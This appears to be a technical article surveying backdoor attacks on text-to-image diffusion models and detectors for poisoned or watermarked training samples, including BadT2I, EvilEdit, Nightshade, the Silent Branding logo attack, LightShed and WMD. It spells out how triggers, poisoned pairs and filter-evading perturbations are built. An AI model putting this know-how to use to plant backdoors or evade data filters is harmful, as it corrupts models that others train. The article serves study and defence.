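# Detecting Watermarked or Poisoned Training Samples in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

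## What a poisoned or watermarked training sample is, and who looks for it

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train such models on large collections of captioned images, many of them gathered from the web, and artists, hobbyists and companies then adapt the released models with smaller collections of their own. These collections may contain *marked samples*, which are image-caption pairs that somebody has altered to carry a hidden signal. A marked sample is *poisoned* if an attacker altered it to control or damage the model. It is *watermarked* if the data's owner altered it to show later that somebody trained a model on the data, and the signal across all the watermarked samples is a *dataset watermark*. The two terms depend on who altered the pair and why, so a poisoned pair and a watermarked pair can be identical.

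Many marks create a *backdoor*, a learned link between a trigger and a target. The *trigger* is a word, character, sentence structure or image pattern, and the *target* is the image, patch, object or style that it makes the model produce. Prompts without the trigger still produce ordinary images, so a user who tries a few of them won't notice the backdoor.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

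Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released model from 2022 with three main parts. An image autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z$, and can expand a latent back into a picture. A text encoder splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, $c$. A U-Net, a type of neural network, removes noise from latents. Ordinary training changes only the U-Net.

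One training step goes as follows. The program takes an image-caption pair, computes $z$ and $c$, and draws a random step number $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$. It then mixes the noise into the latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so a small $t$ gives an almost clean latent and a large $t$ gives almost pure noise. The U-Net receives $z_t$, $t$ and $c$ and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The training loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over pairs, steps and noise draws:

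$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This formula applies equally to accurate and doctored captions. To poison the model, an attacker only needs to add training pictures that have a certain patch in the corner and captions that always begin with a certain character. The loss then falls when the U-Net uses the character to predict the patch.

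To draw a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. At each *denoising step* the U-Net predicts the noise and the sampler removes some of it, until a clean latent remains for the autoencoder to expand. The U-Net in fact makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $s \geq 1$, the guidance scale:

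$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each region of the forming image supplies a query vector, and each token supplies a key and a value, which the layer computes by multiplying the token's vector by two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a query vector, the layer computes

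$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

Each entry of $M$ gives the weight of one token in one region. The weights for a single token, laid out as a grid, form its *cross-attention map*. In a picture of a man near a beach, the map for "beach" is bright where the sand will be. The model produces a map for every token, including a trigger, at every denoising step.

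*Fine-tuning* continues this training, with the same loss, on a smaller dataset, for example to teach an existing model a painter's style or a person's face. Some people update all the weights. Others use LoRA, a method that takes less compute, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The *marking rate*, the share of training samples that carry a mark, can easily be high in fine-tuning because the datasets are small. In a set of 800 pairs, 160 marked pairs give a marking rate of 20%.

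### Four kinds of marked sample

The best-studied kind of poisoned sample pairs a trigger in the caption with a target in the image. For example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a dog in a field, captioned "A dog runs across the field", and paste a 128-by-128-pixel smiling face into the upper left corner. The attacker then puts a zero-width space in front of the caption. This character is invisible on screen, but the text encoder still turns it into a token. After training on enough such pairs, the model adds the face to any picture it generates from a prompt containing the invisible character. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) used this combination of trigger and patch.

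The trigger can also be in the image, paired with a false caption. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) stamped a fixed pattern on photographs of things other than garbage trucks and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They took this method from BadNets, an older attack on image classifiers, and did not change the training procedure. When they prompted the model for a garbage truck, it often drew something else, or drew a truck with the pattern on it. They tested marking rates from 1 to 20 percent, which they called the "poisoning ratio", the usual term when the marks are malicious.

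Pixel changes too small to see can poison a training sample without a visible patch or a false caption. For example, a photograph of a dog, correctly captioned "a photo of a dog", can be altered so that its encoded features resemble those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pairs begins to draw cats when prompted for dogs, which is roughly how the tool Nightshade corrupts a concept. The attack requires no secret trigger, because an ordinary word such as "dog" is enough to produce the wrong image.

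Data owners can hide a mark in the same way. Suppose a painter publishes harbour scenes with truthful captions and a faint pixel pattern in each image. A model fine-tuned on these paintings reproduces traces of the pattern, and the painter can use a program to look for them in the model's pictures. Owners can also use a backdoor. *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies schemes in which the owner types a secret trigger into a suspect model and checks whether a signature or logo appears. A stored image-caption pair from such a scheme looks just like the one of the dog with the smiling face.

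### The standard test attacks

Four attacks from 2022 to 2024 appear repeatedly in detection research, including work from 2025. They differ in what the attacker changes, and this determines which detectors are worth trying.

BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, comes closest to plain data poisoning. It has three versions, which add a patch, swap one object for another, or impose a style. To turn dogs into cats, for instance, the attacker takes pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in the captions and adds the trigger. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered prompts that yield the target, reached 98.8 percent for patches, 73 percent for objects and 75.7 percent for styles. The trigger's cross-attention maps showed that it acted on the patch in the patch version, on the cat's nose, whiskers and ears in the object version, and on the whole picture in the style version.

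Sources disagree on whether BadT2I is pure data poisoning. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as data poisoning, while Pan and colleagues list it among the attacks that also alter the training objective. Strictly, Pan's group is right. The patch version applies the ordinary loss to the marked pairs but adds a term that keeps the model's predictions on clean pairs close to those of an untouched copy. The other two versions train the U-Net to imitate that copy's predictions instead of the true noise. An attacker who only contributes files to somebody else's dataset cannot make these changes. However, Zhai and colleagues also tested the patch attack without the extra term, and plain poisoning still implanted the backdoor, though the model reproduced the patch less exactly and its ordinary pictures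 degraded more.

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes an older attack that retrains only the text encoder, using text alone and no image-caption pairs. One part of the loss keeps the vectors for clean prompts close to those from the original encoder. The other pulls the vectors for triggered prompts towards the original encoder's vectors for a target prompt. In the paper's example, the trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter, and using it in a prompt for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The U-Net is unchanged, but it receives the vectors for the wrong prompt.

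Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, framed their attack as a new training loss. For a trigger in the caption, this is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on a clean pair and the ordinary loss on the target image with the trigger appended to the caption. With equal weights, as in their experiments, this amounts to training on a dataset that contains both pairs for every caption, so an attacker who controls only the training data could come close to it. The same does not hold for their version with an image trigger, which changes the noise that the U-Net has to predict. They trained the caption version with LoRA and found that its success depended heavily on the choice of trigger. The nonsense word "mignneko" worked on both of their datasets. "Anonymous" worked on captioned celebrity faces but badly on captioned Pokémon pictures, where adding the word to a caption barely changed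 the text encoder's output vectors.

EvilEdit dispenses with training. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, directly rewrote the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers. For each old matrix $W$ they looked for a new one, $W^*$, that treats the trigger's vectors $c_{tr}$ as the old one treated the target's vectors $c_{ta}$, while staying close to the old matrix overall:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^*}\; \lVert W^*c_{tr} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert_F^2$$

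The constant $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The problem has an exact solution that a program can compute in about a second. A further term protects the separate words of a trigger phrase, so that "beautiful cat" sets off the backdoor but "cat" alone does not. In their comparison, Rickrolling used 635,561 texts, BadT2I used 500 image-text pairs, and EvilEdit used no training samples and turned "beautiful cat" into a zebra every time. Later attacks along this line include *REDEditing* (2025) and *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which the trigger is the meaning of a sentence, regardless of wording.

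EvilEdit's backdoor is in the model's weights, and the training set contains no marked samples, so searching or cleaning the data would miss it. The same is true of Rickrolling in its original form.

Researchers also rebuild these attacks as training pairs under the same names, which can be misleading. Gao and colleagues did so for three of them, with a marking rate of 20 percent. For their version of Rickrolling, they fine-tuned the diffusion model on captions containing a look-alike of the letter "o", paired with a picture of Hello Kitty. Their version of BadT2I uses the word "university" as its trigger instead of the invisible character. A report that a detector finds Rickrolling samples in a dataset refers to this kind of reconstruction, and is not evidence about detecting a tampered text encoder. Detectors that examine prompts work on more kinds of attack, because a backdoor has to respond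 to its trigger however it got into the model. Wang and colleagues tested their prompt detector on all four attacks, plus a fifth whose trigger is a sentence structure ("The child at table drew on big paper").

### Three questions and the people who ask them

*Sample-level detection* means deciding whether a stored training pair carries a mark. The most obvious user is a trainer who has collected pictures from the web and wants to clean them before use. The trainer has all the files and can watch the training run, but does not know the trigger, the target or even whether any marks exist.

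Somebody who downloads a finished model has the weights but usually not the training data. This user can check whether a given prompt contains a trigger, which is called *prompt-level detection*. Struppek and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could get a trigger into an innocent user's prompt by offering a tool that suggests better prompts and adds the trigger to them. The attacker could spread the model itself under a web address that differs from the real one by a character or so.

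The data owner wants to know whether somebody trained a particular model on a particular dataset, which is called *dataset-level detection*. The owner knows the marks because they made them, but can often only send prompts to the suspect model and look at the images it generates.

An infringer who has taken a dataset without permission and suspects a watermark also wants to find the marked samples, in order to drop them. Gao and colleagues describe the infringer as having all of the files and full control of the fine-tuning, but not knowing which files are marked or how. An honest trainer is in the same position, so the same sample-level detector that protects the trainer from an attacker also helps an infringer remove the owner's evidence. If a fifth of the collection is marked, an infringer who removes that fifth can keep using the other four fifths, and the owner's test may no longer reveal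 that use.

The questions overlap a little. After training a model, a trainer can run a prompt detector over the stored captions and use the results to judge the samples, as Gao's group did with an existing detector for comparison. But a good score on one question is still weak evidence of how a detector will do on another, because the person asking has different things to work with.

### How to read a detector's scores

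Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pairs, 200 of them marked, and a detector gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The marking rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. The *true positive rate* is the share of marked samples that the detector flags, 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean samples that it flags, 40 out of 800, or 5 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are marked, 180 out of 220, or about 82 percent. It drops when marks are rarer, even if the true and false positive rates stay the same. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate, about 0.86. Some studies report plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy is 94 percent here, but a detector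 that never flags anything would still score 80 percent, because 80 percent of the samples are clean.

All of these figures depend on where the detector's designer sets the threshold between suspicious and clean, but the *AUROC* does not. It is the probability that the detector gives a random marked sample a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two marked samples score 0.9 and 0.6 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the marked sample scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, and anyone cleaning a dataset still has to choose one, usually without knowing which samples are marked.

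The same measures apply to prompt-level detection, with prompts in place of stored pairs, and to dataset-level detection, with whole models in place of pairs. In dataset-level detection, a false positive is a model that the dataset's owner wrongly claims was trained on it.

All of them assume an opponent who does not adapt to the detector. An *adaptive adversary* knows the detector and designs marks or countermeasures against it, and a detector can score very differently against such an opponent than on the standard attacks.

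## Inspecting images and captions before training

Dropping a marked sample before training prevents it from doing any harm. At this stage the trainer has only the images and their captions, but some marks are still easy to find. A script that lists unusual characters will find a zero-width space or a Cyrillic "o" in an English caption. It won't find a trigger that is an ordinary word, such as "university", or a mark in the image.

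### Does the caption fit the picture?

People who build large web datasets usually run at least one automatic filter, which discards pairs whose caption doesn't fit the image. The filter relies on an alignment model such as CLIP, which consists of two neural networks trained together on captioned images. One network turns the picture into a vector $u$ and the other turns the caption into a vector $v$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

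$$s = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A picture of a cat captioned "a dog running in snow" gets a low score. The trainer chooses a cutoff and drops every pair below it.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, measured how well filtering works against crude mislabelling. To make models draw the wrong thing for an everyday word, they paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Without a filter, the attack worked. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs, in which each attacked concept averaged about 2,260 related clean pairs. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs made 77 percent of the pictures for that concept wrong, and 1,000 pairs raised this to 92 percent. When they updated three released models with 100,000 new pairs each, 1,000 mislabelled pairs gave a success rate above 90 percent.

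The alignment filter caught 89 percent of these mislabelled pairs at a false positive rate of 10 percent. An attacker who planted 1,000 would have about 110 left. That is probably too few for the attack to work, since 500 had only a weak effect on one of the released models.

The reported precision of 91 percent is less informative because it implies that more than half of the test pairs were mislabelled. With 300 mislabelled pairs among 100,000 clean ones, the same filter would flag 267 of them along with about 10,000 clean pairs, for a precision below 3 percent. A company with billions of pairs may accept losing about a tenth of its clean data, though Shan and colleagues point out that unusual but clean samples help a model handle rare cases.

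The same filter should catch other samples with false captions, such as the stamped photographs labelled as garbage trucks or the cats relabelled as dogs in BadT2I's object version. The dog with a smiling face pasted in the corner would probably pass, because its caption still describes the dog correctly.

### How Nightshade keeps the caption true

Nightshade aims for the same effect on the model as a mislabelled cat, but with a picture that people and alignment models still recognise as a dog. It builds each poisoned pair in three steps:

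1. The program ranks real captions by how close their text-encoder vectors are to the vector for "dog", and picks at random from the top 5,000.
2. It asks an openly available diffusion model for "a photo of a cat". The result, $x^a$, is a typical cat as diffusion models see it.
3. It takes the real dog photograph $x_t$ that belongs to the caption and looks for a small change $\delta$ to its pixels that makes its features resemble the cat's:

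$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert F(x_t+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\bigl(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the diffusion model's image feature extractor, which in Stable Diffusion is the autoencoder's encoder. The first term pulls the dog's features towards the cat's. The second penalises any change larger than a budget $p$, measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms. With $p = 0.07$ and 500 optimisation steps, processing one picture took about a minute and a half on a single graphics card.

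The U-Net then learns from a latent that resembles a cat's, paired with an accurate caption about a dog. An alignment model uses its own image encoder, which the change $\delta$ does not target, so the model still recognises a dog.

Nightshade also needs far fewer samples than mislabelling. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary, so they shift the model's weights in many directions, while the poisoned ones all shift them towards producing the same typical cat. About 50 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, and 200 gave more than 84 percent. A large dataset offers little protection, because the poison only has to outweigh the clean pairs for one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pairs, more than 92 percent of nouns each appear with fewer than 0.04 percent of the images. A filter therefore has to catch nearly all of the poison to be useful.

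The filters of 2023 did not come close. Shan and colleagues gave the trainer generous knowledge, including the method for making the poison, and tried several filters, mostly against 300 poisoned pairs per concept:

| Filter | Poisoned pairs caught at a 10% false positive rate | Drop in attack success after filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caption doesn't fit the image | 47% | under 4% |
| Unusually high training loss | 47% | under 5% |
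| Unusual training gradient | under 32% | not reported |

The loss filter takes one measurement with an untouched model rather than tracking how fast a new model learns each sample. The gradient filter flags image-caption pairs that would push the weights in an unusual direction. In the first two rows, about 159 of the 300 poisoned pairs remain after filtering, which is still enough for the attack.

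Counting how often each concept appears is an unreliable way to detect an attack. An attack on "dog" adds captions about dogs, but concept frequencies vary too much in clean data for the increase to stand out. Between two random draws of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, a larger web dataset, more than 19 percent of concepts differed in frequency by over 30 percent. Adding 300 poisoned pairs changed the frequency by less than 30 percent for over 91 percent of the attacked concepts. Replacing all the captions with new ones from BLIP, an image-captioning model, lowered the attack's success by less than 6 percent. BLIP often captioned the altered dog image "dog" or something similar, which recreated the poisoned pair.

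These failures probably occur because alignment models and diffusion models use different image features. An alignment model mainly captures what a picture shows, while the diffusion model's encoder has to preserve fine detail so that the decoder can rebuild the image. Shan and colleagues suggested that a trainer might build an alignment model that responds to the same features as the diffusion model, but they did not try it.

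### LightShed learns from the tool itself

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) presents a much better detector, which does not use the caption. It exploits the fact that protection tools for artists have to be easy to get. Anybody can run Nightshade on their own pictures and obtain as many before-and-after examples as they want. The same is true of Glaze, an earlier tool from the same research group that alters an artist's pictures so that their features resemble another style. Glaze is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model on 10 or 20 works by one artist, and it is designed for cases where most of those works are protected. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by June 2025.

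LightShed trains an autoencoder on such examples. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, but this one learns to suppress the picture's content and output only the perturbation, meaning the pixel changes that the tool added. For a clean picture the output should be almost blank. The program then measures the output's Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. A blank output has an entropy of zero, and a varied one scores higher. Martin, Chan and Ma, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models* (2026), give the default threshold as about 0.07, above which LightShed treats the picture as poisoned. It can then subtract the reconstructed perturbation from the picture to get a cleaned version.

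LightShed detected 99.98 percent of the images poisoned with Nightshade and flagged none of the clean images in the test. The best filter from 2023 missed more than half of the poisoned images and flagged a tenth of the clean ones. The comparison isn't quite fair to the older filters, which had no poisoned examples to train on, but anyone training a model can get such examples for free.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated LightShed on Glaze and report that a single model can recognise several kinds of perturbation. Recognising several known tools is easier than recognising one missing from the training data, and an outside study gives some evidence on this. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, ran the LightShed detector with its original weights and threshold. They used perturbations from Glaze, Nightshade,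 and Nightshade followed by Glaze, with random Gaussian noise in three grain sizes for comparison. They multiplied each of these six patterns by six masks at eight strengths and overlaid the results on one clean picture, producing 288 test images, 48 for each pattern.

| Pattern added to the picture | Average entropy of LightShed's output | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |
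| Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Gaussian noise, fine | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Gaussian noise, enlarged 2× | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Gaussian noise, enlarged 4× | 0.002 | 0% |

The table's 50 percent detection rate for Glaze probably understates how often LightShed would catch an ordinary Glazed picture. The 2025 paper describes the table's rates as results for protected images, but each rate is a whole number of 48ths, and the totals agree only if the rates are for the masked patterns. The 2026 version describes them that way. Masks weaken a perturbation, and at the lowest strength LightShed flagged only 30.6 percent of the test images across all patterns. The table suggests that Glaze is harder to detect than Nightshade when a mask has weakened both, and that applying both tools makes a picture easier to detect.

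The noise tests used patterns that LightShed had not learned. It flagged most of the pictures with fine random noise, which does not protect an image. It might therefore also flag grainy photographs or noisy scans, although a test on one base picture can't show how often. It never flagged the coarsest noise, presumably because that looks unlike anything in its training data. LightShed could miss a new protection for the same reason until somebody obtained the protection tool and retrained the detector on its output.

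Martin and colleagues then tried to design a less detectable pattern. They put fine noise in busy areas such as foliage and coarse noise in flat areas such as sky, and varied the noise's statistics from picture to picture. LightShed's detection rate for this pattern was between its rates for Glaze and Nightshade. They designed the pattern to test the detector rather than to protect images, so the result does not show whether an equally irregular pattern could also mislead a diffusion model.

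### Why invisible changes leave traces

Nightshade limits how much its changes alter a picture's appearance to a person, but it does not directly limit what a neural network can detect. Nightshade and Glaze also make their changes by a fixed procedure, which leaves regularities that a detector can learn.

Martin and colleagues looked for these regularities with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Straight edges and shading concentrate a picture's energy in a few directions, so its spectrum looks like a star. Glaze and Nightshade changed the energy mainly along the existing arms of the star, whereas independent random noise would spread its energy evenly. The changes follow the picture's own edges and shading in a consistent way, which helps explain how they can be hard for a person to see but easy for a network to learn.

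For one shaded cube, the spectral difference maps show both tools removing energy from the lowest spatial frequencies, while the averages over all directions show them adding it. The main observation, that the changes line up with the picture, does not depend on which is right.

In a test of LightShed's internal responses to nine pictures, each in four versions (clean, Nightshade, Glaze, and both protections), the network grouped the images mostly by what they showed, so a protected picture stayed close to its original. Within each group, though, the clean and Nightshade versions formed separate clusters, and the Glaze version overlapped with the version that had both protections. The second and third layers responded most strongly to protection, and the deeper layers responded much less. LightShed seems to rely more on mid-level texture than on any change in the apparent subject.

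A third experiment provides weaker evidence. It blacked out one square of the clean picture at a time and measured the average difference from the protected version, to see where the perturbation depends on the content. But blacking out a bright square changes the picture far more than an invisible perturbation does, so the maps mostly show brightness. The paper acknowledges this for the smoothly shaded cube, where the maps for all the tools looked nearly the same.

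These results concern one detector, and Martin and colleagues caution that detectors of other designs may respond to other features. Instead of detecting which images are protected, a trainer could run every image through a model that removes the perturbations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models, given a simple text prompt, removed the perturbations of six protection schemes better than specialised attacks did.

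LightShed and the image-to-image models let trainers clean poisoned pictures and use them, which weakens an argument that Shan and colleagues made for Nightshade. They reasoned that even perfect detection would suit the artists, who didn't want anyone to train on their pictures, because trainers would drop the poisoned ones. That holds only if trainers discard the pictures they flag instead of cleaning them.

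### Searching for watermarks of an unknown kind

LightShed needs examples from the tool that made the marks. A trainer who suspects a private watermark has none, and may not know what kind of watermark to expect. *Finding needles in a haystack* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents WMD, a detector built for this situation. It requires no watermarked examples or decoding program, only a second collection of images known to be clean and closely resembling the suspect one.

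WMD trains a small neural network $f_\theta$ to give low scores to the clean reference images and high scores to the suspect images. In its simplest form, with $N$ images in each collection, training reduces this quantity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{reference}} f_\theta(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{suspect}} f_\theta(x)$$

If both collections contain many unmarked beach photographs, the reference collection pushes the scores of beaches down during training and the other collection pushes them up, so the two effects cancel. Nothing in the reference collection cancels the upward push from a watermark, so the watermarked images end up with higher scores.

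In practice the cancellation is imperfect, and WMD compensates in two ways. First, the loss gives extra weight to reference images that still score high, while treating all suspect images about equally. In one test this raised the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.968. Second, every few rounds the program discards the lowest-scoring suspect images and retrains the network from scratch on the rest, so that the watermarked share of the remaining images grows. It stops when 5 percent of the suspect collection is left, which matches the marking rate used in the experiments. A real trainer would not know the marking rate, and so would not know where to stop.

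For each test the suspect and reference collections held 10,000 images each. Table entries are ranges over three image sources, first with one kind of watermark in the collection and then with several kinds mixed:

| Watermark | How it marks the image | AUROC, one kind | AUROC, mixed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LSB | Changes the lowest bit of pixel values | 0.84–0.85 | 0.72–0.73 |
| DctDwtSvd | Changes frequency components | 0.96–0.97 | 0.90–0.91 |
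| HiDDeN | A neural network adds a message | 0.94–0.95 | 0.83–0.84 |
| StegaStamp | As HiDDeN, but built to survive more distortion | 0.89–0.94 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Stable Signature | The image generator's altered decoder adds it | 0.93–0.94 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Tree-Ring | Hides a pattern in the generator's latent frequencies | 0.81–0.82 | 0.70–0.71 |

Six older detectors, built for visible watermarks, anomalies or backdoor samples, scored between 0.508 and 0.522 on DctDwtSvd, which is close to guessing. WMD is clearly better, but its output still needs checking. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it found 93.8 percent of the DctDwtSvd marks at a false positive rate of 10 percent. In a collection of 10,000 images with 500 marked, that means 469 marked images and 950 clean ones, so about a third of the flagged images really carry a watermark. (Some of the other published rates need caution.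 For StegaStamp on ImageNet, WMD supposedly finds 81.9 percent of the marks at a 10 percent false positive rate but 90 percent at 8.2 percent, and both can't be true.)

The mixed collections had lower scores, possibly both because different marks make the task harder and because each kind was rarer, covering 1.25 or 2.5 percent of the images instead of 5.

Finding suitable clean reference images is the biggest practical obstacle. In the tests with photographs, the suspect and reference images were random samples from the same dataset, a nearly ideal match. Pan, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a match may be hard to find in practice. If the reference images came from different cameras, or from a website that compresses its files differently, the network could learn to detect those differences instead of the watermark. For one painter's harbour scenes, a clean collection in the same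 style may not exist outside the painter's own studio.

The six watermarks in the table are also mainly for tracing individual images or identifying AI-generated ones. An owner's dataset watermark has to leave a trace in a model trained on the data, which may require a stronger or more repetitive pattern. Such a pattern might be easier for WMD to find, but these scores aren't enough to tell.

### A logo that looks normal in every picture

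The detectors described so far look for false captions or for pixel changes that don't belong. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned a dataset without using either. In their scenario, a company that wants free publicity takes a popular set of high-quality images, adds its logo to some of them and uploads the result to a site where people share training data. A user who trains a model on the set and prompts it with "A photo of a backpack on a sunny hill" then gets a backpack with the logo on it.

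The attack has no text trigger. It relies on a model's tendency to memorise anything that recurs in its training images, even if no caption mentions it. Jang and colleagues first showed this by fine-tuning SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, on pictures that included the same toy in various places and styles, with captions that left it out. When they prompted the model for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every image.

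The same logo pasted in the same corner of every picture would be easy to notice, so the attacker uses an automated process to place it more carefully. The attacker first trains a diffusion model to reproduce the logo. The program then repeatedly adds a little noise to a training picture and removes it, with a prompt asking for the logo, until the logo appears somewhere plausible, such as on a shirt or a bag. An object detector finds that spot, and a second model checks that the logo matches the original. The program redraws only that small area in the style of the picture, so a black-and-white photograph gets a black-and-white logo. Finally, it zooms in and sharpens the details so that the logo is clear enough for the victim's model to learn. The program does not change the captions.

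A filter that judges each image-caption pair separately has little evidence of tampering here. The caption should still match the image, since captions rarely list every object in a picture. The image has no hidden perturbation of the kind that LightShed learns to reconstruct, and a person looking at it sees an ordinary bag with a logo. A reviewer would have to compare many pictures to notice something suspicious, which is that the same unfamiliar logo appears on a bag, a wall and a coffee cup in otherwise unrelated pictures.

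Detection therefore has to compare images across the set. The attacker's own checking program can find the logo in a picture, but it needs reference images of that logo, which a trainer doesn't have. A trainer could adapt it by cropping everything that looks like a logo from every picture and looking for an unusually large group of similar crops. WMD's comparison with a clean collection might also pick out a repeated logo, if a suitable clean collection existed. Either approach would raise false alarms on unpoisoned data, because street photographs contain plenty of real logos and a set made to teach one style often repeats the same objects. The trainer would therefore still have to decide which repetitions were planted.

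## Measuring how fast each sample is learned during fine-tuning

A repeated mark is hard to spot when a trainer checks files one at a time, but the repetition should make the model learn it early. Suppose 160 of 800 captions start with the word "university", and their pictures all have the same patch in the corner. In every epoch, or pass over the dataset, 160 samples push the model's weights toward linking the word with the patch. A caption about a green dragon with small wings may fit only one or two pictures, so the model should learn the patch sooner than the dragon. Anyone who controls the training run, whether an honest trainer or an infringer, can look for samples that the model learns unusually early.

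### Low loss in image classifiers

The idea comes from image classification, where a model gives each picture one label from a fixed list. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) marked 10 percent of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using nine attacks in turn. Under every attack, the average loss fell much faster on marked pictures than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the nine attacks, the average loss on marked pictures was almost zero after two epochs. The marked pictures are easy to learn because the classifier can predict their label from the trigger alone.

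Li and colleagues found that simply dropping the pictures with the lowest loss early in training doesn't work. Marked pictures have a lower loss on average, but the loss stays high for some of them, which matters because some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 marked pictures. If the trainer waits beyond about 20 epochs, many clean pictures have a low loss too.

Their method, ABL, adds a trap that keeps the loss of clean pictures from falling too far. For a picture with loss $\ell$, the program minimises

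$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$. A picture with a loss of 0.8 gets ordinary training. If its loss drops to 0.3, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean pictures end up hovering around 0.5, while the loss on marked pictures falls fast enough to escape the trap. After 20 of 100 epochs the program sets aside the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss. In a test with BadNets at a 10 percent marking rate, the precision of this 1 percent was poor without the trap and improved at once on CIFAR-10 when they switched it on.

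ABL trains the model in reverse on the pictures it has set aside, raising their loss. This weakens the link between trigger and label for all the marked pictures, including those it never identified. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 7.7 percent. The method was weaker against attacks that blend the trigger into the whole picture, perhaps because clean pictures can contain similar patterns.

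This design limits ABL's use as a detector. If 10 percent of the pictures carry marks and the program sets aside 1 percent of all pictures, it can find at most a tenth of the marked ones. That is enough for reverse training, but deleting only those pictures would leave at least 90 percent of the marked ones in the dataset.

### Why low loss is a poor guide in diffusion models

Gao and colleagues tried ABL on watermarked datasets for text-to-image models. They fine-tuned for 10 epochs and flagged the 5 percent of samples with the lowest loss as marked. In most of their tests, this seems to have worked no better than picking samples at random. They concluded that a diffusion model adapts faster to marked samples, but that the difference appears in the network's internal features and not in the training loss.

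There are at least two plausible reasons. First, a classifier's loss can fall to zero as soon as it recognises the trigger, whereas a diffusion model has to predict noise across the entire picture. Second, a patch of 128 by 128 pixels covers only one sixteenth of a 512 by 512 picture, so even if the model learned the patch perfectly, the rest of the picture would still contribute its usual loss.

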